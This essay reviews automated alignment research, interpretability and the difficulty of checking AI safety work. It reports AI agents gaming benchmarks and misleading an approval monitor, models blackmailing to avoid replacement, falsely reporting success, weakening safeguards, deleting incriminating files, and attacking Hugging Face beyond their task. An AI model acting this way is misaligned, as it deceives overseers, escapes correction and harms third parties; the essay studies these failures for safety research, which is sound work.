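In 26 of the 39 cheating attempts, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, an agent wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans (a few attempts fell into more than one group). One agent planned how to describe its data to make it look generic. Only one attempt reached the top three for the failure it targeted, a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked, and no cheating attempt became a reported result.

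The low rate is encouraging, but it includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's misbehaviour still tends to show in its reasoning, but it warns that future models may differ. The researchers add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that cared more about its score could tamper with the scoring or report only its best runs.

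### A weaker model aligns a stronger one

Plans for automated alignment depend on one generation of AI aligning the next, and the August report also includes an early trial of this step. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some, but not most, of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training examples but not devise new training methods. It had to improve all ten kinds of behaviour together, and the researchers rejected any solution that made the model more likely to recognise that it was being tested.

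In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

This is a more relevant test than retraining a model with 2 billion parameters, and a better result than the April trial on Sonnet 4. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the 65%, so some of the gain may be specific to the audit. The two models were also close in ability, at 156 and 158 on a general index of AI capability. People who have to supervise a superintelligence will face a much larger gap. The researchers did not check whether the improvement lasts through extensive further training on other tasks, which commercial models undergo.

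### How much of the breakthrough has arrived

Automated alignment research, which was only a plan in 2023, is now usable for problems that can be scored. Agents can propose a method, test it and improve on it for days without help, for a few dollars an hour, and at least some of what they find works beyond the benchmarks they were given.

Chen and colleagues have since described their result more narrowly. In a revised version of the paper, they dropped "Reliably" from the title and added "Well-characterized" before "Alignment Failures". They also revised a sentence saying that an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, determines whether a fix works, so that it now refers to benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance. The change matters because fallible humans chose those benchmarks, inspecting about 25 questions and 25 model responses by hand before including each one.

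Wen and colleagues concluded in April that the main bottleneck is shifting from having ideas to designing good evaluations. Agents may not be ready to take over that work. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, an October study led from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to build benchmarks for other research agents. The benchmark it built alone was too easy to be much use, since Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. When a person gave the agent detailed instructions and chosen sources, Opus 5 scored 65.9 on a test about peer review, but still 84.4 on one about avoiding dead-end research ideas. The unaided benchmark came from a single run on a subject the agent picked, so the subject may explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues expect agents to need less help as models improve.

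In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the blogger frmsaul (2026) wants the field to build many more scored safety problems, so that AI improves at safety research as fast as it improves at capabilities. But frmsaul accepts that some questions are hard to turn into a score, including whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, which a developer most needs to know before building a superintelligence.

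Testing may be slow even where results can be scored. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test. Chen and colleagues warn that more serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and rare or new failures may have no benchmark. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

Anthropic hopes to extend the results from crisp tasks, which have an answer that can be checked, to fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success. Bowkis and colleagues expect undetected errors to accumulate on fuzzy tasks. Anthropic thinks better weak-to-strong methods could train agents to do fuzzy work well even though their human supervisors judge it imperfectly. This would require a method that works across many subjects and on large models, but the only one Wen and colleagues tried on a production model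 made no measurable difference.

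## Whether automated research can be trusted where results cannot be scored

Anthropic's agents made progress wherever people had given them a score to raise, but developers have no score that measures whether the next system is safe to release. Jan Leike thinks developers can work around this. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, think the lack of a score could lead a careful developer to release a dangerous system by mistake.

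### Leike's argument

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that people only need to build a trustworthy AI researcher as good as they are, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. He reasons that if people can work out how to align a superintelligence, a model with the same abilities can too.

Leike thinks such a model is close. At the start of 2025, Anthropic's alignment researchers wrote most of their code by hand, but by the end of the year Claude wrote almost all of it. Claude also ran standard experiments mostly on its own, searched other models for misbehaviour, and read most of the transcripts. Since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it has passed the brainstorming interview that the team uses to test research ideas. Leike expects the remaining steps to be small improvements on existing models, so developers could adjust their safeguards along the way.

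Leike bases his trust on how well simple fixes have worked. Early in 2025, he was nervous enough about new models to write an internal memo, which he says "didn't age well". At the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most models would blackmail people to avoid being replaced. Anthropic then added some training material aimed at behaviour like this blackmail, and its tests found essentially none from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

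The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 is a reason to be cautious about such test results. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one agent that noted the attack was outside its intended task but went on, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

Leike himself points out the main weakness in his plan. He agrees that alignment research is a hard fuzzy task, and Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 working on how to supervise such tasks but made little progress. He is not sure why, but his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which Anthropic has reliable answers don't benefit from reasoning, so its methods had nothing to improve.

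Leike suggests several ways around the problem. Parts of the field already have scores, such as PGR for weak-to-strong training and automated audits for finished models. Elsewhere, researchers could write grading criteria, let agents optimise against them, and tighten the criteria whenever the agents found a loophole. Agents with poor research judgement could try many ideas and leave people to pick the good ones. The agents could also repeat the most interesting experiments many times. If all this failed, people could keep making the difficult judgements while agents did the engineering. He says these judgements take up only a very small part of his team's time.

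These are sensible ways to find good ideas, but repeating an experiment helps much less if every copy of the agent makes the same mistake.

### The chain from one agent to the next

Bowkis and colleagues ask whether the plan could fail even if every agent did its research honestly, without sabotaging it.

The plan treats AI development as a series of agents, starting with Agent 0, which must not be scheming. At each stage, many copies of the current agent, Agent N, work with people to align its successor, Agent N+1. They produce an *overall safety assessment*, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, given all the evidence. It could be a formal safety case, a risk report or simply an expert's judgement. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. The hope is that if each step up in ability is small, the current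 agents can do the extra research it requires.

The assessment has to show a low risk and also be calibrated. If a developer judges a hundred systems to have a 1% risk of scheming each, about one should turn out to be scheming. The assessment must also estimate how well people will be able to check Agent N+1's research, because the next assessment relies on that research and an error in one can carry over into later ones.

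Capability researchers can train a model and run a benchmark to see whether it improved. Alignment researchers have only proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and someone has to judge what the results mean for Agent N+1.

Bowkis and colleagues call this a *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task*, meaning a fuzzy task on which people's judgement is systematically flawed. Many fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people struggle to state a rule for recognising a bus in a photograph, but they recognise buses reliably, so a model can learn from their answers. People find it much harder to judge whether an honesty test on a weak model is evidence about a strong one. If they tend to get this wrong in the same direction, a model that learns from their answers will pick up that bias.

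At first, people would make most of these judgements and agents would run the experiments, but running experiments also takes judgement. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour decides what to look for, how to set up the situation, and how to interpret and present the outcome. Later, agents would invent the metrics as well, and a flaw in a metric would affect all the research that relied on it. By then, people would oversee the research by reading the agents' reports, as a funding body does with its grant holders.

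### Why the errors would be harder to catch

Human researchers make mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes in automated research would be harder to find:

1. Developers train agents to produce work that human reviewers approve of. This removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
2. Agents make mistakes that people would not make, so reviewers may not look for them. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, for instance, and so reveal its purpose to the model being tested.
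3. Copies of an agent share the same training, so they are likely to repeat the same mistakes across many studies.
4. Agents produce far more research than people. Reviewers have to hurry, and they have more trouble seeing how the studies depend on one another.
5. A solution for superintelligence may rest on ideas that people cannot follow, and then no reviewer could find the mistake.

Today's models show some of the tendencies behind this worry. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reports success in 29% of samples. But researchers caught these cases, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. They predict that errors will get past reviewers on harder tasks, which the first reason makes plausible.

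A reader who replied to Leike's essay gave another argument for the third reason. Human science is trustworthy because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. A field that relies on one model, or a few closely related ones, loses much of that protection. Using models from several companies would restore some variety, but those models have probably learned from much of the same text.

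### Ten studies that share a flaw

Even if every study is sound, people can draw the wrong conclusion when they combine the results. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that Agent N+1 is scheming and runs ten studies to find out. An agent that isn't scheming passes every study, and a scheming agent has a 50% chance of passing any given one. Agent N+1 passes all ten.

If the studies are independent, a scheming agent has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing them all, which is one half multiplied by itself ten times. The probability that Agent N+1 is scheming is then:

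(0.5 × 1/1,024) ÷ (0.5 × 1/1,024 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.1%

But suppose the studies all share one flaw, so that a scheming agent that passes one passes all of them. Ten passes are then no more evidence than one, and the probability of scheming is still 33%.

The developer will often not know whether the studies share a flaw. Suppose they all rest on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the assumption is right, the studies are independent, but if it is wrong, a scheming agent passes every time.

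| How the studies are related | Chance that a scheming agent passes all ten | Probability that Agent N+1 is scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10% chance of a shared flaw | 10% | 9% |
| Always pass or fail together | 50% | 33% |

In the middle case, another hundred studies of the same kind would still leave the probability at about 9%. To lower the probability, the developer would have to test the assumption itself or run a study that doesn't depend on it. Agents that can easily produce more studies help here only if they produce different kinds of study.

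Bowkis and colleagues also give the example of ten papers that all assume the same theory of how language models behave. They warn that links between studies can be hard to spot, because a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two seem related. A new ability can also undermine many studies at once. If Agent N+1 learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had assumed it couldn't would fail.

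Engineers who write safety cases have methods for mapping such links, which may help. A developer could also ask an agent to pick a few key studies for people to check closely, but would then have to trust the agent's choice.

Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to train agents to make these judgements well. One is to train them on a related task that people can check, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that they also learn to design better tests. This works only if the existing tests measure honesty. The other is scalable oversight, in which people and AI systems break a hard question into easier ones. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue and a person decides one crucial point. Existing methods suit claims that follow step by step from others, but they don't handle safety assessments well, because a safety assessment combines many probabilities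 that depend on one another.

They treat both as open research problems and propose experiments. In one, an agent hides errors in a collection of papers, and a second team tries to find them with AI help. The results would show developers how often errors are missed, at least for the kinds of error the agent planted.

### Judging the work and judging the worker

Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because people can judge research in two ways. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, they can check what it says, which he calls output-focused evaluation, or look at who wrote it and how, which he calls process-focused evaluation. Most judgements combine the two.

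This distinction shows a gap in Leike's argument that people will be able to check an automated researcher because it works in their own field. When researchers read a colleague's paper, they usually have good reason to believe the colleague was trying to do good work. They may not have as good a reason to believe this about an AI, so they have to check its paper more carefully, even if it is no harder to understand. To learn about the process that produced the paper, they can study how the AI behaves on tasks they can check, examine its internals and test it for scheming.

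Carlsmith also sorts research by how people evaluate it. People judge some work by whether a number goes up. In what he calls normal science, people have to interpret results, but they can test their interpretations with new experiments. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predictions about the distant future, people can only think and argue, and their track record is much weaker.

Alignment includes all three kinds of research. Carlsmith expects that building the first trustworthy automated researcher will mostly require normal science, which people are fairly good at judging. That researcher could then run huge numbers of experiments on oversight, interpretability and how training carries over to new tasks. The results would help people decide how far to trust AI with conceptual work.

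Carlsmith replies to several pessimistic arguments, including the claim that making a superintelligence safe requires deep theoretical understanding that experiments can't provide. He answers that relativity was deep theory too, and physicists could test its predictions.

Another argument is that any AI capable of serious science would scheme. One reply is that the models of 2025 were quite unlikely to be scheming, and that the first automated researchers would probably resemble them if they arrived soon. If those researchers did scheme, the first response should be to look for another plan. People might still use their research temporarily where they could check it very thoroughly.

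He also points out that capability researchers, drug companies and many others need to evaluate AI's work, so companies will spend heavily on solving this problem. Until they succeed, it will slow capability research too. But he warns that mistakes in those fields may matter less, and that the solutions could come too late for alignment.

Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis's group less than it might seem. He accepts that even the first automated researcher's safety case is partly conceptual, since someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do this without much help from AI. That seems reasonable for the first agent, when people can still read much of the evidence themselves, but less so for agents several steps later, when there will be far more evidence and AI will have produced most of it.

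### The mathematics of 2026

OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts of October 2026, many with proofs a computer can check, show that AI can make research breakthroughs where people can tell right answers from wrong ones.

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, regardless of whether the author was careful, careless or dishonest. In Carlsmith's terms, the check on the output is so strong that people hardly need to know about the process. A proof checker would reject the compelling but false mathematical proofs that Bowkis and colleagues list among the errors of current models.

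Reliable checking also means that failed attempts do little harm. A model can attempt many problems, and mathematicians can keep the successes and ignore the rest. A developer can't do the same with safety assessments without knowing which ones are right.

Some alignment questions could be put in a form that a computer can check, but a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove, and Großmann argues that human values and intentions are too varied and changeable to supply one. Even with an exact statement, checking can be very hard. For a common type of neural network, verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. For systems that can run any program, it is undecidable whether an alignment property holds for every possible input, so no procedure, including one devised by a better AI mathematician, can always give the right answer.

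These are worst-case results, and Großmann says they do not rule out proofs about restricted systems or narrow properties. A developer might prove, for example, that an agent can take only actions on an approved list. Such a proof would make the agent safer to use but wouldn't show what it would do with more freedom.

AI could also prove theorems about training. Suppose it proved that a method always produces an honest model if the training data meet some condition. A computer could check the proof, but people would still have to judge whether real data meet the condition and whether the theorem's definition of honesty is the right one. The proof would help by leaving people fewer things to judge, but those judgements could still be wrong.

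So proofs may settle a small part of alignment, and benchmarks like those in Anthropic's experiments cover a larger part. The decision to release a much more capable system would still depend on whether the proofs and benchmark results apply to it.

### Whether safety research speeds up as much as capability research

If capability research is easier to score than safety research, AI may speed it up more. OpenAI's November figures show that agents help more with some tasks than others. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed unaided an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. These increases may not reflect ability alone, since researchers may have changed what they gave the agents.

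The success rate also varied widely by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. Results are fairly easy to check for both types, so being able to check the result does not guarantee success.

These figures provide little evidence about fuzzy work. In its September analysis of success rates, OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably excluded much of the work that is hardest to judge. It also found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

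OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottleneck. If human judgement takes up 5% of the work in alignment research and AI does everything else instantly, the research can go at most 20 times faster. If judgement takes up 20%, the limit is five times. Leike's remark that judgement takes very little of his team's time is therefore encouraging. But if agents produce 20 times as many results, people will have more to judge, and the limit will be lower.

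Even for AI research as a whole, companies give different accounts of the speed-up. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times that a major factor in Google's recent progress was that AI was helping to improve its successors. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*).

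Both statements could be true, because AI can help with many steps without speeding up the whole process much. The speedup may also have grown since the October report. But without a shared measure of progress, outsiders cannot tell how much has changed.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had more access at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Readers can't fully check this estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

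AI can double the pace of research without being able to do all of it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) reports early results from a new test by the research group Epoch AI and concludes that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D.

None of these estimates shows how much faster alignment research has become. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report from METR's tests of public models that capabilities are also getting harder to measure as they improve. This fits Carlsmith's point that evaluation problems affect capability research too. This difficulty also makes it harder for developers to know how close the deadline is.

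### Who gets the AI labour

Companies also have to choose to use their automated researchers for safety. They already employ many human researchers, most of whom work on capabilities. A company that feels it can't move those people to safety work because of its rivals may feel the same about its AI agents.

A fixed share might still be enough. If a company always gave 5% of its AI labour to alignment, that labour would grow in amount and quality as its models improved. Alignment might even gain more than capabilities if capability research ran short of computing power first. But both possibilities depend on how hard alignment turns out to be and on the company keeping to its 5% when a rival gets ahead.

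Some evidence suggests that companies can change their priorities. EconoTimes reports that contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI, counted in workweeks, rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute rise of any research area that OpenAI tracked. The company attributed the rise to new hires, staff moving into safety work, and the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. The count is a rough guide to where researchers put their effort, and it does not measure how much computing power they received, which was the Superalignment team's main complaint. A plan that depends on automated alignment research also needs this kind of shift to happen before a serious incident.

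Agents doing safety work need supervision too. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

Carlsmith says he has no fancy answer to the shortages of time, staff and computing power he warns of. He thinks holding back AI capabilities would remain extremely important even if automated alignment research worked, because rushing that research during an intelligence explosion would be extremely dangerous.

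## Interpretability and Anthropic's 2027 goal

If people can't judge an AI's research from the papers it writes, they might still learn something by using interpretability to look inside the AI that wrote them. In April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed, by 2027, to reach the point where interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems".

His longer-term aim was a "brain scan" that would very probably find a model's tendencies to lie or seek power, its vulnerability to jailbreaks, and its general strengths and weaknesses. Developers would use it as doctors use an MRI, scanning the model, treating it, then scanning it again. He would bet strongly on having a reliable version within five to ten years. But he also thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so by his own estimates the full scan would probably come after people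 needed it.

The deadline still looks close to where he put it. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic calls it plausible that its systems could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, and concluded with some uncertainty that it probably could not fully automate AI research and development.

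Amodei proposed several ways to help interpretability mature in time. He asked Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it, and academics to join in, since much of the work needs little computing power. He opposed a law mandating interpretability scans because nobody yet knew what it should require, but he supported making companies disclose how they test their models.

He also wanted more time for interpretability research. He thought export controls on chips might give the United States and other democracies a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability before building truly powerful AI. If both countries reached that point at the same time, he expected the pressure to make any slowdown essentially impossible. An extra year could matter a great deal because the field is so young. But a lead provides that time only if whoever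 holds it chooses to slow down, and a lead over China doesn't remove the competition between American companies.

### How the methods work

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, which it transforms many times before producing a word. Researchers call these numbers activations and can record all of them.

The simplest way to interpret activations is to study one neuron (one number in the list) at a time. This worked to some extent on early image models, where researchers found a neuron that detected cars and saw that it responded to wheels underneath. But in language models, most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. The cause is *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each.

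For example, two neurons can represent three concepts. Concept A sets the neurons to (1, 0), concept B to (−0.5, 0.87) and concept C to (−0.5, −0.87). If only one concept is active, the two values identify it. If all three are equally active, they cancel out and both neurons are at zero. The arrangement works as long as few concepts are active at once.

A *feature* is a combination of neurons that corresponds to one recognisable concept. To find features, researchers train a *sparse autoencoder*, a smaller network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features:

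activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is the pattern of neurons for one feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. In the basic version, training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

reconstruction error + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy of the activation. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. People or another AI then name a feature by looking at the text that activates it. Anthropic found a feature for hedging or hesitating and another for genres of music that express discontent.

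Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei said that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, 30 million is at most about 3% of them.

Features act on one another in groups called *circuits*. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". By April 2025, researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, mostly by hand, but Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

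Researchers can also change what a model does by changing its activations. Anthropic once strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. The pattern that researchers add or subtract is called a *steering vector*, and they can make one without an autoencoder. They give the model two prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether it is in a test, and take the difference:

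v = activation on the "test" prompt − activation on the "real" prompt

Subtracting a multiple of v while the model works should then make it less inclined to treat its situation as a test.

### Why Google DeepMind changed course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that the team was disappointed by the progress of this work, both its own and others'. Most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and act as agents. Models also show *self-repair*. When researchers switch off one part, other parts compensate, so the experiment doesn't cleanly show what the first part did.

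The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It judged them by how accurately they reproduced a model's activations with a given number of features, and it improved that score. But nobody knew how much the improvement mattered, because the part an autoencoder fails to reproduce could be trivial or could include whatever an auditor is looking for.

The team learned more when it tried the autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that a detector built from a few clear features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders also performed poorly when researchers used them to try to make a model forget information. They did help researchers discover things they hadn't thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it has information about. The team gave the method lower priority because it didn't seem useful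 enough to justify the field's investment. Anthropic kept working on it, and its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still describes sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool.

DeepMind's team now measures its progress with *proxy tasks*. Researchers choose a goal that matters for future AI, such as stopping models from behaving differently in tests. They then find a version they can attempt on a current model, where it would be clear if they failed. They begin with the simplest methods, including asking the model or reading its reasoning, and develop something new only if those don't work. They aim to stop open-ended exploration after two weeks and look for a task that would validate their findings.

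The team knows that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts like "I should lie now" could score perfectly and still miss strategic deception. Anthropic's automated researchers exploited their scores in much the same way. Still, proxy tasks can show a research team within months that a method isn't working, which is valuable when the deadline may be near. The team doesn't rule out that the more ambitious aim could succeed with time and investment, but regards it as one bet among several.

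### Whether a scan could rule out deception

According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision for interpretability is probably dead and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking. Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team and helped found the field, no longer accepts the intuitive case for relying on interpretability, which is that a deceptive AI would find it much harder to fake its internal computations than its answers.

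Nanda's main objection is that evidence from inside a model is as seriously flawed as evidence from its behaviour. Interpretability tools miss some features and misdescribe others, and researchers have no known correct answers to check them against. Models also seem to contain many messy special-case rules alongside their tidier structure. Signs of deception are useful evidence, but failing to find any proves little, because nobody knows whether an auditor would need to understand 90% of the model or 99.99% of it to rule deception out. A clever model might also learn to organise its computations so that a particular tool gives misleading results.

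He still wants interpretability as one of several layers of defence. A *probe*, a simple detector that developers train on a model's activations, takes very little compute to run and could trigger a slower, more demanding check when it detects something suspicious. Even a fairly weak detector helps if it makes different mistakes from the other layers.

Nanda allows that large numbers of AIs doing research might find something that people haven't. A plan that counts on this works only if automated research arrives first and people can trust its results, so one future breakthrough would depend on another.

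*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which a member of OpenAI's interpretability team wrote in a personal capacity, defends the original programme. It compares testing a model's behaviour to finding a fault in a program by making it print messages, each of which gives a small and possibly misleading clue. Understanding the mechanism is more like using a proper debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. It also argues that a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning on a new kind of AI. People who understand the fix have a better chance of adapting it, or at least of noticing that it is about to fail.

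Researchers have made progress on small models. In 2022, explaining one simple behaviour took a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had more than 1,500 channels. OpenAI's newer method explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenAI's researchers trained new models designed to be easy to read. The essay suggests that the field could get as far as an interpretable model equivalent to GPT-1, which dates from 2018.

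Every existing interpretability technique scores exactly zero on the field's strictest measures of understanding, so researchers use weaker measures. The essay treats this as a sign that the field has plenty of room to improve and enough ways to measure improvement. That view is reasonable for a research programme, but the zero scores are discouraging for a safety plan whose deadline may be a year away.

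One critic, commenting on the essay, argued that full understanding is unattainable because an AI absorbs more of the world's detail than any person could hold in mind. To answer even one question about a model with certainty, the critic added, an auditor would have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model changes the answer. Another reader supported the ambitious programme because acting on a warning signal gives models an incentive to hide from it, and deeper understanding may be harder to evade. This reader considered a research agenda promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour.

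The two sides mostly agreed about what to fund. The critic wanted ambitious work to continue as part of a wider portfolio, and thought much of it was more likely to apply to very different future systems. But neither side gave a reason to expect full understanding by 2027.

### What suppressing test recognition revealed about Claude Sonnet 4.5

A partial tool can still help with a decision about a real model. Anthropic showed this in 2025 when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. One set of 100 prompts put the model in invented workplaces where it could gain by misbehaving. In one, a compliance scan was about to uncover the model's misconduct, but the model could delete the incriminating files during a maintenance window, when the deletion would go unlogged.

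The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, had taken misaligned actions on about 11% of these prompts, while Sonnet 4.5 took none. But Sonnet 4.5 also commented more than 80% of the time that the situation looked like a test. The improvement might be real, or the model might have behaved well because it recognised the test.

To find out, researchers selected 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed related to recognising tests. Ten were autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and four were steering vectors from pairs of contrasting prompts. The researchers subtracted one direction at a time while the model worked through the scenarios. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that subtracting any of the directions made the model mention testing less often, and subtracting some made it misbehave. The highest rate of misbehaviour was 8% to 9%,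 and most rates were between 0% and 5%. In the compliance scenario, the model normally refused emphatically to delete the files, but it deleted them when the researchers suppressed one of these directions.

The researchers also suppressed ten randomly chosen features at the same strength. This produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model was not enough by itself to make it misbehave.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives this as its main example of useful partial understanding. It says the tests had been measuring evaluation awareness rather than alignment, and that the correction revealed misalignment at a rate of about 8%. The system card supports a more moderate conclusion. The 8% was close to the worst result from 14 attempts, and the researchers had tuned the steering to produce the largest visible effects without making the model incoherent. The model also deleted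 files without the reasoning aloud that usually accompanies such behaviour, so the steering may have impaired its thinking.

In scenarios about sabotaging research, suppressing test recognition raised Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, compared with more than 40% for Sonnet 4. In scenarios about financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but had also improved in ways that didn't depend on recognising them.

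So interpretability corrected a misleading score, although nobody understood in detail how the model recognised tests. The best results came from a steering vector based on one pair of prompts, a much simpler method than the autoencoders the field had worked on for years. But the problem came to light without interpretability, because the model had written in plain English that it might be in a test.

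### Turning activations into text

Anthropic has since developed a method that can reveal suspicions a model doesn't express. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a model is trained to describe an activation in words, and a second copy has to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Closer reconstructions score better, so the descriptions have to carry more of the activation's information as training proceeds.

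The method showed that Claude suspected tests more often than it admitted. In a test of whether Claude would do destructive things while coding, such as deleting important files, the method's descriptions showed signs of this suspicion 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports the same signs on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations with users who had agreed to share them.

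The same thing happened in a simulation where Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Some descriptions suggested that Claude saw the situation as constructed to manipulate it, even when it refused to blackmail the engineer and didn't mention any suspicion. This makes the near-disappearance of blackmail in such tests, which is part of the reason for Leike's optimism, somewhat weaker evidence than it looks.

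Anthropic also tried the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motive. The motive caused dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips. An AI auditor had to work out the motive behind them. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new method and less than 3% of the time without it, even with other interpretability tools. Earlier tools had enabled auditors to succeed at the same task, but only by helping them trace the behaviour to the training data that had planted the motive. In a real model, that data might be very rare or might not exist.

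A fivefold improvement is substantial, but the auditor still failed more than five times out of six on a model with dozens of visible symptoms. The descriptions can also be false. They sometimes mention details that are not in the text, which researchers can easily check, but they could be equally wrong about the model's reasoning, which is much harder to check. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means. The method also takes too much compute to run on every word of a long transcript or to use for large-scale monitoring during training.

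### Interpretability evidence before release

Anthropic now reports interpretability findings in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it knew these actions were transgressive while it took them.

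Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a more systematic process. A Claude-based investigator used a natural language autoencoder to help it read transcripts and look for places where the model's internal state differed from its statements. In one coding session, the model could not run code but wrote that a new game-playing strategy "wins decisively" in its tests. The descriptions of its activations indicated that it internally represented the tests as never having been run. Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns it found pointed to significant misalignment.

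The investigator mostly worked on an early version of the model and transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning. Interpretability helped explain these cases, but the process was not a search of the whole model for unknown problems.

Some of the most important evidence about these models still came from observing their behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5's hacking abilities with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. After disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". The June finding about transgressive actions was a relevant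 warning but had not been enough to change that estimate.

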